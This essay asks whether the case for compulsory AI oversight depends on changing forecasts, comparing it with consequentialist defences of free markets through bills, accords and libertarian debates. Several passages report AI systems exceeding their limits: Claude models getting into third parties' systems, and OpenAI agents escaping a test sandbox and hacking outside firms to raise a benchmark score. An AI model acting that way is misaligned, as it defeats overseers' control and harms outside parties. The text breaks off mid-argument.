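# Does the Case for Compulsory AI Oversight Fail When Forecasts Change? A Comparison with Consequentialist Support for Free Markets

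## Coercive AI measures and the argument from consequences

Some people defend free markets only by their results, so bad enough results would defeat their defence. Would bad enough results also defeat the case for forcing AI companies to accept limits or tests?

Supporters of compulsory AI oversight, like consequentialist supporters of free markets, often argue from results. They expect that AI companies, left alone, will sooner or later build something that does enormous harm, and that the right law would make this less likely. Informed people disagree a good deal about such forecasts. If the whole case for a law rests on them, someone with a different forecast seems to have no reason to support it, and a supporter who changes her forecast seems obliged to change her vote.

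The laws at issue are coercive measures, meaning legal requirements backed by penalties, as opposed to companies' voluntary commitments. The term implies no criticism here, since tax law and food hygiene rules are also coercive.

### Arguing from results

Consequentialism is the view that only good results can justify an act, a rule or an institution. A consequentialist supports a speed limit because it saves enough lives to justify slower journeys, and would stop supporting it on learning that it saved none. A consequentialist libertarian supports free markets and limited government in the same way, because of their good results.

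A person can argue from consequences without being a consequentialist. A legislator may believe in rights that no benefit could outweigh and still vote for a particular law purely because of what she expects it to do. The comparison here concerns the form of the argument someone offers for a law, whatever that person's wider philosophy.

A legislature votes on a law before its results are known, so an argument from consequences must account for uncertainty. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. For example, a 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000.

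Cost-benefit analysis applies this to a decision by adding up the expected gains and losses of a measure, usually in money, and recommending the measure if the gains are larger. Suppose a town can spend $6 million on a barrier that would cut the chance of a $100 million flood from 10% to 2%. Removing eight percentage points of risk is worth $8 million in expectation, so the barrier passes by $2 million. If the engineers had instead forecast a 5% chance of a flood, falling to 1% with the barrier, the expected benefit would be only $4 million and the same barrier would fail.

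### Compute, thresholds, caps and tests

Many proposals for AI law use compute, the amount of computation that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, where a parameter is an adjustable number inside the model and a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

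A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin to apply. The threshold does not itself forbid anything. If a statute set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer of the model just described would have to meet the statute's requirements, which might include publishing a safety plan, while the developer of a model trained with less compute would have no such duties. Researchers disagree about how well compute thresholds identify dangerous models.

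A compute cap, by contrast, is a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use for a purpose, such as training a model or doing research to make models more capable. Caps are one way to carry out pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability. A government can also restrict the supply of compute without setting a cap. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 U.S. Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI. The bill would stop builders directly, and AI developers would later face a shortage of compute.

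A mandatory evaluation is a legally required test of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The developer must hand the model over for testing, or test it to an official standard, even if it sees no need. One example is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley that would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and disclose material such as code, training data and model weights (the model's parameters after training), according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter, another tracker. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and has not become law.

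A test of this kind produces information, and the statute must separately specify what happens after a bad result. It could require only a report, or it could let an official keep the model off the market.

### From pledges to prohibitions

Current American measures to regulate AI range from promises that no court can enforce to a proposed ban backed by prison sentences, so an argument that justifies one may be far too weak to justify another.

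At the gentle end is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

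- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

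The clause about breaking into systems came after several recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set in December. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have held a meeting of its board committee by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary,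 so a company that missed every deadline would be embarrassed but not fined. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Still, companies can sign a voluntary accord for different reasons. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets as keeping a tougher federal regime possible. A company might sign partly to put off a statute. The participants also differed over what they had agreed to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

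Disclosure duties go a step further because they are compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted legislation for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will look for severe risks and what it will do about them. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These duties require a company to tell the public or the state what it is doing, but largely leave it free to continue. California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight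 of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

Limits and bans are the most coercive measures. On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United Kingdom have a bill with the same aim.

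In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar give two definitions of the AI they want to ban, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Because the first definition includes AI that only matches human performance, it is broader than the usual idea of superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.

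The bill also covers systems that meet neither definition. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's list of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, even if the developer deployed it only within its own company. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. The sponsors have said publicly that today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have.

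A temporary pause would accompany the permanent ban. Development of advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, according to ABC News, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

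Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for violations, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. According to Reason, criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that a violation was unintentional.

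The bill seemed unlikely to pass Congress when it appeared. Its critics include the free-market R Street Institute, which published *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). By November, Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. He thought this narrower bill might attract some Republicans.

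### The argument in four premises

People who want compulsion rarely set their reasoning out in steps, but the usual consequentialist argument comes to this:

1. The risk from advanced AI is large enough to call for action.
2. The proposed measure would reduce that risk.
3. Companies will not do enough unless the law forces them.
4. The costs of compulsion are smaller than the gain.

Therefore the government should impose the measure.

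In the terms of cost-benefit analysis, let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if companies do only what they choose to do, and *q* the chance under the proposed law. Let *L* be the loss that a catastrophe would bring, and *C* the cost of compulsion. The argument supports the law when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

The premise about the size of the risk concerns *p* and *L*. The premise that the measure works means that *q* is lower than *p*. Because *p* already accounts for any safety work the companies would do on their own, the premise about companies amounts to the claim that *p* stays high despite that work. The premise about costs is the inequality itself.

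Each of these premises is a prediction. Sanders was forecasting when he introduced the bill with the words "AI is an existential threat to humanity". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, also made a forecast when he told its sponsors that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Anyone who claims that a measure will reduce the risk is predicting how developers and people beyond its reach will respond to it. The sponsors of the proposed ban on superintelligence plainly had the second group in mind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a domestic ban together with an instruction to pursue international agreements, since a superintelligence built elsewhere would be no safer for Americans.

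Any claim about what AI companies will do without being forced is a forecast about how firms behave under competitive pressure. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes remarks by two company heads that suggest a possible reason. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei has said he favours trying to slow down if other countries also slow down. On this account, a company may want everyone to slow down but still decline to go first, and a law could assure it that its domestic rivals will slow down too. The White House Accord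 rests on the opposite forecast, that the companies will police themselves.

The last prediction, about the measure's downsides, covers the money spent on compliance and enforcement, the benefits of AI that arrive late or never, and any harm officials do with their new powers. These downsides vary greatly with the measure. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a large company little, so even a small reduction in risk might justify it. A pause on all advanced development would have far greater downsides, and anyone who defends it on these grounds has to predict a much larger reduction in risk, a much larger loss averted, or both.

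## How consequentialist libertarians tie markets to their results

Economists and philosophers defended free markets by their predicted results long before anyone proposed a law about compute. Consequentialist libertarians expect people to be richer, healthier and happier with markets and a small state than under any feasible alternative.

Wolff (2006), in *Libertarianism, Utility, and Economic Competition*, contrasts consequentialist libertarianism with the rights-based libertarianism that the philosopher Robert Nozick pioneered. Rights-based libertarians think coercing peaceful people is wrong in itself, regardless or almost regardless of the results. Suppose a government wants to tax people to pay for vaccines. A rights-based libertarian objects that the tax would take people's money without their consent. A consequentialist asks how many lives the vaccines would save, what the tax would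 discourage, and whether anyone could supply the vaccines without it.

### What markets do, on this view

Much of the case for markets concerns knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather what millions of people know about their own needs and circumstances, but that prices let people use this scattered knowledge. The philosopher Christopher Freiman gives an example in *A Utilitarian Case for Libertarianism* (2016). A scientist in Arizona buys up coffee beans because she needs an extract for a new arthritis drug, and the price of coffee rises. A runner in North Dakota, who only slightly prefers coffee to tea, sees the price and switches to tea, which leaves more beans for the scientist even though he has never heard of her.

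The runner only wanted to save money, so the example also shows how markets reward people for helping strangers. A shopkeeper makes money by selling what customers want, whether or not she cares about them. Property rights matter for a similar reason, since few people would grow tomatoes that anyone could take.

In *Debate*, an exchange in the magazine Reason, Freiman adds an argument about lobbying. When a state can hand out subsidies or write rules that shut out competitors, firms will spend money trying to win these favours, a practice economists call rent-seeking. Firms have less to gain from lobbying a state with few such powers, so a firm that wants to get rich there has to make better or cheaper products.

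Consequentialist libertarians support quite different institutions. Hayek favoured a guaranteed minimum income, and Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which the government would pay people who earned less than a set amount. The legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts taxation and eminent domain, the state's power to take private land for public use. David Friedman, Milton's son, would replace the state with competing firms that sell law and protection. Their disagreement is partly factual, because they have different expectations of how badly governments would use a given power and how well private firms would do the same job.

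Law professor Michael Rappaport, who calls himself a moderate libertarian, gives special weight to the poor because an extra dollar does more for them than for the rich. In Law & Liberty's *James Bruce’s Critique of My Consequentialist Libertarianism*, he writes that if capitalism impoverished people while communism made them rich and harmonious, following capitalism "would be morally abhorrent". He doesn't see this as a problem for his view, because he thinks the world is nothing like that.

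A libertarian could try to escape this dependence on facts by arguing only from rights, but she would lose a good argument for competition. Wolff imagines a printing press that opens next to a hand-copying business and ruins it. The copying business's owner may lose as much as he would have if a rival had burned down his shop. A consequentialist can justify protecting him from arson but not from competition, because competition brings everyone cheaper and better goods and arson doesn't. Someone who argues purely from rights can't use that answer. If she says that people have a right to compete, Wolff replies that she is assuming what she needs to prove, since nobody has a right to harm others in whatever way they like.

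### Suppose the Marxists were right

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, wanted libertarians to notice how much their views depended on economics. He first raised the issue in 2011 in *What If You Were Wrong about Economics?*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a blog whose contributors supported markets and cared about the poor. He addressed it to libertarians who argue from rights but also believe that markets make most people better off.

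Brennan asked readers to imagine that economists prove a strictly libertarian society would be a disaster. Even if everyone respected property rights, 10% of people would starve, 80% would live near subsistence and only 10% would prosper. The economists also show that most people would prosper in a social democracy, meaning a market economy with substantial redistribution or social insurance. Brennan then asked readers what they would advocate, and why.

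Brennan returned to the question in December 2013 with a more general version, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *If the Facts Were Different*. He asked whether readers would still support markets if the empirical claims of Marxist economics were true and those of mainstream economics were false. He thinks the Marxist claims are usually "wildly wrong", but he wanted to find out which facts the moral argument depends on by seeing whether changing a fact changes someone's conclusion. He also asked whether we should switch to central planning if alien technology made it work much better than markets, and what we would owe one another if people could neither feel pain nor die.

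Some libertarians think this is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Brennan replies by distinguishing necessary truths, such as 2 + 2 = 4, which could not have been false, from contingent truths, which could have been false had the world been different. Brennan considers it a contingent truth that free trade benefits most people in the long run.

Brennan expects resistance from followers of the Austrian school of economics, some of whom hold that economists can work out their main principles by reasoning alone. Even if they are right, he says, how we come to know something is a separate matter from whether it could have been false. Economists derive many models by pure deduction, but anyone who says a model describes an actual economy is making an empirical claim and could be mistaken.

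Brennan's argument requires only that consequences matter to some extent, not that consequentialism is true. As he points out, the great majority of rights-based and duty-based moral theories accept this, including those descended from Immanuel Kant's. So most rights-based libertarians would also have to count mass starvation heavily against their preferred institutions. Unlike them, a consequentialist would have no considerations besides consequences to weigh against it.

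### Levatter and Henderson reply

Ross Levatter, a radiologist who writes about libertarian theory, attacked the 2011 version of the thought experiment twice. In *Experiment THIS!*, he argues that Brennan asks readers to imagine something nearly impossible. He compares it to supposing that demand curves slope upward for all goods, so that people always buy more of a thing as its price rises. Brennan doesn't explain why 90% of people would stay poor if they were free to trade with one another, and Levatter doubts that our moral intuitions about such a strange world can teach us much about this one.

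Levatter nevertheless says that in that world "no sensible person would any longer advocate libertarianism". He thereby concedes most of what Brennan wanted, an admission that the facts bear on whether libertarian institutions are justified.

Brennan also denies that the facts would have to be so strange for libertarians to be wrong. *Imagine Markets Stink. It's Easy if You Try* lists more ordinary possibilities, which could all hold even if demand curves slope downward. Buyers and sellers might be so irrational, and so slow to learn, that markets work much less well than textbooks suggest. Private charity might do far worse than social insurance. Legalising drugs might cause more harm than a better-run drug war.

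The list answers the charge of impossibility, but its milder examples threaten much less of the case for free markets. If charity turned out to do worse than social insurance, a consequentialist would have a reason to support social insurance but no new reason to oppose a free market in bread.

In *The Brennan Thought Experiment*, Levatter replied with twelve further objections of widely varying quality. One is that Brennan describes an economic system and its terrible output but not its inputs. People on a barren rock would be poor under any system, and some people might be starving by choice. But Levatter's quotation stops before the part of Brennan's original wording that describes a social democracy in which most people prosper. Comparing the two societies makes little sense unless they have the same people and resources. In another version, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in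 Bet On It's *The Able Slave*, Brennan also specifies that the poor are poor "through no fault of their own".

Levatter draws a better objection from his work with X-rays. Once an X-ray film is fully exposed it is black, and doubling the exposure makes no visible difference. Similarly, he argues, Brennan's disaster is so extreme that almost everyone will give the same answer, however much or little they care about rights. He proposes asking instead whether someone would still support a libertarian society if it made one person worse off and affected nobody else, then if it harmed two people, then three, and so on up to seven billion. The number at which she gives up on the libertarian society shows how much weight she puts on her principles.

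Levatter's series improves on Brennan's test. Brennan asks whether any facts could change a libertarian's mind, and the answer is nearly always yes. Levatter's series tests how bad the facts would have to be, which may differ greatly between two people who both say that results matter.

The economist David Henderson sided with Levatter on the website Econlib. He particularly liked the historical argument that the spread of markets lifted people out of the poverty Brennan asks us to imagine markets causing. One commenter pointed out that a physicist in 1900, shortly before quantum mechanics, might have been just as confident that the universe ran on deterministic laws. Another replied that engineers still use Newton's laws, and that any new economics would likewise have to explain why market societies have done reasonably well. A third objected that history supports markets in general, while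 Brennan was asking about a strictly libertarian society. This objection seems right, because most of the countries that grew rich through trade also had taxes, public works and regulations. Their success is therefore weaker evidence for a minimal state, one that provides only police, courts and an army.

The two sides moved closer. Brennan agreed that his question was not really about economics, and Henderson called that progress in a follow-up on Econlib (2013). Henderson also granted that the thought experiment had some value for teaching, though he still agreed with Levatter that it was a poor measure of how much someone cares about consequences.

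### Freiman against Kuznicki

In the Reason debate, Freiman defended the proposition that the best case for liberty is consequentialist. He accepts that a consequentialist would have to be a communist if communism worked, but asks, "so what?" He argues that the case for eating french fries would also fail if humans could photosynthesise, and that this is no reason to stop eating them now.

The reply works because nobody expects to start photosynthesising. It works nearly as well against Soviet-style communism, which did great harm in the many countries that tried it. It is much weaker against a market economy with one more regulation, because economists disagree about many regulations. Supporters of compulsory AI oversight can't use it so easily either, because some informed people already believe claims that would undermine the case for oversight if true, such as that the chance of catastrophe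 is very low.

Jason Kuznicki, who argued against the proposition, agrees that freedom makes people better off but objects to resting the case on that. He says he often can't work out what would make him happiest, and he doubts that anyone could do the calculation for a whole society. His example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which voters' representatives adopted after long deliberation. A consequentialist who wants to condemn it has to claim that its opponents suffered more than its supporters gained. Kuznicki suspects that people who make such claims choose their numbers to fit the answer.

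He also thinks rights put the burden of proof in the right place. If everyone has a dignity that entitles them to liberty, whoever wants to lock someone up has to justify it, and the prisoner doesn't have to show that her freedom would be good for society.

Freiman answers the point about ignorance by saying that theory and experience have taught us enough about property, prices and government failure to compare broad systems. Even Hayek, who worried about the limits of knowledge as much as anyone, had little doubt that liberal capitalism outperforms socialism. This answer is good for large comparisons but weaker for small ones. For instance, Freiman says consequentialists can settle libertarian quarrels over copyright by adopting whichever system social science supports, but social scientists may not know which system that is.

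He barely addresses the burden of proof in his reply, but a consequentialist could also place one on people who propose interventions. If most interventions of some kind have failed, it makes sense to demand good evidence before trying another. The burden would grow or shrink with the track record of such interventions. The philosopher Michael Huemer's presumption against coercion, by contrast, rests on ordinary moral judgments about how people may treat one another.

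Freiman and Kuznicki also disagree about catastrophes. Freiman thinks it absurd to forbid a petty theft that would save millions of lives. Kuznicki says a rights-based libertarianism need not be "impossibly strict", and Nozick suggested that people might be allowed to violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Freiman thinks allowing such exceptions amounts to giving up the theory. He compares it to an astronomer who insists that the planets circle the Earth, admits that Mars doesn't fit, and says we need not be strict about it.

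The comparison is a little unfair. An astronomer whose theory fails for Mars has made a false prediction, but a moral principle can have limits from the start. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch doesn't bind someone who stops to rescue a drowning child. Still, Freiman has found a real difficulty, because once a theory of rights allows an exception for catastrophes, its defenders need forecasts to tell when a catastrophe is likely.

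### Why one bad result changes little

It would be strange for a consequentialist libertarian's support for free markets to "collapse" suddenly after one disappointing study, even if that person cares only about results. There are two reasons for this.

First, the consequentialist libertarian's evidence is broad. Levatter mentions that only about a third of families in seventeenth-century Virginia had chairs or benches, and that Louis XIV's wine froze in his castle in winter. Poor Americans now live better than Louis did in many ways. One failed privatisation would hardly count against such a large improvement. Her case also rests on general mechanisms. People learn from prices that something has become scarce, whether it is coffee, copper or a plumber's time, so an economist who finds one market working badly has learned only a little about the others.

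Rappaport uses this breadth to escape a dilemma posed by his critic James Bruce. Bruce argued that if freedom always increases welfare, the argument for it is no longer really about consequences, and if it only sometimes does, liberty is never safe. Rappaport answers that institutions built around freedom produce the best results "to a dominant extent". He expects exceptions, perhaps including benefits for the poor, and thinks that someone who accepts them is still a moderate libertarian.

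Bad market results also count for less until someone compares them with the alternative. *A Utilitarian Case for Libertarianism* notes that the basketball player LeBron James misses about half his shots, but his team should replace him only if it has somebody better. Freiman then describes a town that needs a levee. Each resident would like the others to build it, so perhaps nobody does. Turning to the government may not help, because voters have a similar incentive. A single vote will almost never decide an election, so each voter would like the others to study the candidates' flood plans, and the town may elect people who build a bad levee. A critic of markets has to show that real officials, chosen by real voters, would do better.

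The second reason is that many consequentialists defend rules or institutions rather than judging each case separately. Freiman calls his version institutional utilitarianism. He considers a surgeon who could save five patients by secretly killing a delivery worker and using his organs. Counting lives seems to favour the killing, but a law that allowed it would make people afraid to enter hospitals, and many more would die for lack of treatment. So the law should forbid it.

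Rappaport relies on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that people are too biased and too poorly informed to work out the best action every time. Hare thought they do better if they learn firm rules that usually lead to good results, and learn not to break them even when an exception looks beneficial. The economist Abba Lerner took a similar view of free trade in a 1957 article that Econlib quotes. He accepted that the rule would be wrong in particular cases "if one knew all the attendant circumstances", but usually nobody knows them all.

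The rule itself still depends on its results. If free trade generally did worse than protection, a consequentialist would have to give it up. But she would need evidence from many cases, which might take years to gather. This makes her support steady, but she could also be slow to notice that the world had changed.

### Ignorance and bad motives

Hayek argued that uncertainty about the future is a reason to favour freedom. In a passage of *The Constitution of Liberty* that the Foundation for Economic Education printed as *The Case for Freedom* (1960), he writes that if people were omniscient "there would be little case for liberty". Because nobody knows in advance who will find a better way of doing something, it is better to let many people try. Others can copy the successes and drop the failures. An agency with an exclusive right to act would end this experimentation, however clever its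 staff.

This changes the force of Kuznicki's objection. He quotes Hayek's criticism that utilitarians assumed far too much knowledge of the effects of particular actions. But Hayek also appeals to results. He supports freedom because he believes it will, on balance, do more good than harm, and he thinks our ignorance makes this more likely.

Henderson thinks that Hayek overstated the point. He writes on Econlib (2017) that even a government that knew exactly what everyone wanted might have no desire to give it to them. So the case for markets would survive perfect knowledge, as long as officials remained selfish. Freiman's runner shows that a market, by contrast, can get useful behaviour out of people who have no interest in being useful. In *Robust Political Economy* (2011), the political economist Mark Pennington judges institutions by how well they cope when people both know little and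 act in their own interest, and he concludes that markets and limited government cope best.

This kind of argument works under a wide range of assumptions about human beings, which is a considerable strength for a consequentialist. But it still depends on factual premises, because people can learn from trial and error only if they notice their errors and survive them. Hayek admits that freedom carries "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority", and he accepts this because he expects a net gain. He was thinking of setbacks a society could recover from. If a private experiment with AI could end in a disaster that left nobody to learn from it, his argument would give much less support to letting everyone try.

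### Can anyone judge a market by its results?

All of these writers assume that one can assess the results of markets. Semrau (2024), in *Are Markets Amenable to Consequentialist Evaluation?*, denies this for individual markets. He argues that their consequences are a "joint production", with no principled way to separate one market's from another's.

Freiman's coffee bean example illustrates how hard it is to tell how much of the patients' relief comes from the coffee market if the arthritis drug works. The scientist also needed laboratory equipment, trained assistants and shipping, and there might have been no drug if any of these had been missing. The coffee market can't be judged by its share of the benefit if nobody can tell what that share is. Semrau concludes that a market's moral status cannot depend on its consequences.

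Semrau's argument is aimed at the debate over which things people should be allowed to sell. A consequentialist libertarian usually defends a whole system of property and exchange, and she can compare that system with another without working out how much each cause contributed to the results. The argument poses more difficulty for her when she praises or condemns a single market. Even then, she could compare a country that allows the market with the same country under a ban. That comparison measures the effect of a law, which is all a legislator needs to know. A cost-benefit case for an AI law can likewise compare the world with and without the law.

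### Do consequentialists ever change their minds?

Caplan, a libertarian but not a consequentialist, complains instead on Econlib (2013) that consequentialists feel an urge to "stretch the truth". He says a consequentialist who opposes a war is tempted to claim that it will certainly make things worse. Caplan would say only that killing thousands of innocent people requires strong reason to expect a much better outcome, and that nobody has such a reason. He thinks consequentialists of all political views share this fault, with the possible exception of his colleague Robin Hanson.

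He finds their opinions suspicious for three reasons. They favour much the same policies after studying philosophy and social science as they did before. They then keep these views for years, although in principle they should drop a policy as soon as its expected net benefit falls one cent below a rival's. They are also very confident, even though nobody has time to read more than a small fraction of the relevant evidence.

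Caplan offers no survey or count to back this up, though many readers will recognise the type. The best replies came from commenters on his post. Vipul Naik suggested that consequentialists treat libertarianism as a Bayesian prior, an initial estimate that they adjust as evidence comes in. Someone with good grounds for thinking that price controls usually backfire should change their view only slightly after reading about one that didn't. Malcolm Kirkpatrick added that information takes effort to gather. A firm principle may be shorthand for a large empirical argument that would take a lot of work to reopen.

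These replies answer the complaint about stability fairly well. The one-cent rule would produce constant switching only if two policies were nearly tied and people could measure the difference. Where the estimates are rough and the gap is wide, a reasonable person will seldom switch. The replies do less to explain why people's conclusions match the politics they started with, and they don't excuse overconfidence. Someone who relies on a rough summary of the evidence ought to sound less certain. Supporters of an AI law who argue only from its predicted results will be tempted to exaggerate too.

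Some libertarians do change course. Crooked Timber's *Broken Hearts* (2020), a post on the closing of the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, describes a movement split by recent political crises. Some members were becoming more committed to markets, while others wanted to put democracy at the centre of libertarianism and to understand the causes of racial inequality.

### How much support would collapse

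For a pure consequentialist, the premise is true. She would have to abandon free markets if their results were bad enough, as Freiman and Rappaport both say outright. The results would not have to be terrible. Wolff calls the position "a hostage to fortune" because someone might devise a form of market socialism with all the benefits of capitalism and a few more. A consistent consequentialist would then seem obliged to switch.

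Wolff also thinks pure consequentialist libertarians are rare, if any exist. Milton Friedman argued from both freedom and efficiency, and people with mixed views like his would have to decide which mattered more if the two conflicted. Some would probably still support markets that had become somewhat less efficient than the alternative, though few would if people were starving.

Smaller changes in the evidence would alter libertarians' views on one policy at a time. A consequentialist might come to accept social insurance, then stricter rules on pollution, and still want markets to supply most goods. She would probably give up her support for a minimal state early, since it depends on the strong claim that governments do harm in almost everything they attempt. She would turn against markets in general only if the evidence showed that some other system could feed and house people better, and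 the record strongly favors markets on that point.

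## What it takes for a case to fail when predictions change

Consequentialist libertarians admit that bad enough results would end their support for free markets. A critic of AI regulation can demand the same admission from people who want to force limits or tests on AI companies, and then point out that forecasts about AI are much shakier than the historical record of markets. Call this the parity argument:

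1. Support for a policy that rests only on outcomes ends when the outcomes turn bad.
2. The case for compulsory AI oversight rests only on predicted outcomes.
3. Those predictions may well change.
4. So the case for compulsory AI oversight may well collapse.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is almost true by definition if "bad" means worse than the alternative and "outcomes" means the outcomes legislators expect when they vote.

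The second premise is the weakest. Some arguments for oversight concern who should make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training larger models for six months, listed several questions about society's future with AI and declared that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Someone could accept that and still think the technology fairly safe. But the argument doesn't justify any particular law, since the public might vote against a pause. Anyone arguing for a specific cap or test will usually have to predict its effects.

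Opponents of regulation also rely on predictions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. His case would weaken if those benefits turned out to be small or the risks large, just as a supporter's would if the opposite happened.

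The third premise is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that events of the previous few months convinced him that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Views that change this much in a few months can easily change again. But they can change in either direction, and his moved towards more caution. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% can't expect new evidence to lower her estimate to 1% on average, because then she should say 1% today. If she sees a good chance of revising her estimate downwards, she must also see some chance of revising it upwards.

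Even if we grant all three premises, it doesn't follow that the case for oversight may well collapse. A hiker's forecast of tomorrow's temperature will probably change by a degree or two overnight, but that doesn't give her a reason to leave her coat at home. The premises show at most that the case is conditional, meaning its conclusion would change if certain facts were different. The critic has to show that the case is fragile, meaning its conclusion reverses under changes well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

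### Imagined worlds and new evidence

Brennan asked readers of Bleeding Heart Libertarians about alien technology that made central planning work. His question was about a different possible world, so we learn nothing about real planners by answering it.

The case for limits on AI also depends on a fact about the world, namely that no law of nature prevents machines from becoming much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. If there were such a law, there would be little reason to stop anyone from training larger models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denied that any such barrier exists, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Companies have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, so the barrier does not exist and the case is not weakened by depending on its absence.

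New evidence about the actual world, by contrast, should change people's views. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that until the hack he would have called a forced slowdown "premature", and that OpenAI in particular may now need to stop and fix its models. A long run of clean tests should make people less inclined to support a slowdown.

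Some imagined worlds are close enough to ours to matter in practice. Soon after the 2023 letter appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, declined to sign it but wrote that there was "a world not so far from this one" in which he would back a pause. He said one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough. Such a tragedy could happen within a week, so events were much more likely to change his position than alien technology is to change a libertarian's.

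### The break-even point

How far a forecast must move before it changes the verdict depends on the other numbers in the case. The simplest version of the argument for a law compares the fall in risk, *p* − *q*, with the cost of compulsion. It helps to split both of these up. Let *e* be the share of the risk that the measure removes, so that *p* − *q* = *p* × *e*. Let *C* now stand only for ordinary costs, including compliance, enforcement and the benefits of AI that arrive late. Let *A* be the expected harm from misuse of the new power, for instance by officials who use a licensing law to punish a company they dislike. With *L* still the loss from a catastrophe,

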